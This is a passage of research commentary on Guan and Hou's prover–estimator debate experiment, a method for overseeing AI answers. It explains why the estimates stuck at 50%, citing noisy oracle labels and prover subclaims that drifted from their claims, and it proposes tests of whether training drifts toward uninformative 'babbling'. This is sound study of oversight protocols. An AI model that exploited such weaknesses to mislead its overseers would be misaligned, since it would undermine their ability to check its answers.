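Estimates of 50% also wouldn't be stable against a capable prover. In the theoretical game, a prover that can identify a true subclaim can challenge an estimate of 50% as too low and gain half of the stakes at that stage. If the prover didn't do this, either it couldn't identify true subclaims or it hadn't learned to use that ability.

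The estimator's poor progress is also hard to attribute to the game's incentives, because it was trained directly on labels and wasn't competing for reward. The labels may have been the problem, since Guan and Hou describe the oracle's feedback as noisy and only weakly related to correctness. If labels are close to random, 50% is the best estimate an estimator can give. The prover's subclaims also drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, so even perfect labels might have given little information about the original answer.

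Guan and Hou call these failures structural rather than a result of scale, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes. Their results show that this set-up failed to learn, but not that prover–estimator debate has an uninformative equilibrium or that training tends towards one.

Guan and Hou's proposals would help distinguish these possibilities. They suggest making the oracle reliable first, then training the estimator on coherent subclaims until its estimates improve, and freezing it before training the prover again. If a stronger prover then earned more against the frozen estimator, the original outcome was not an equilibrium for provers of that strength. Researchers could also test whether training tends towards babbling by starting with a prover and an estimator that already communicate well, training both together, and checking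 whether the estimates drift back to 50%.
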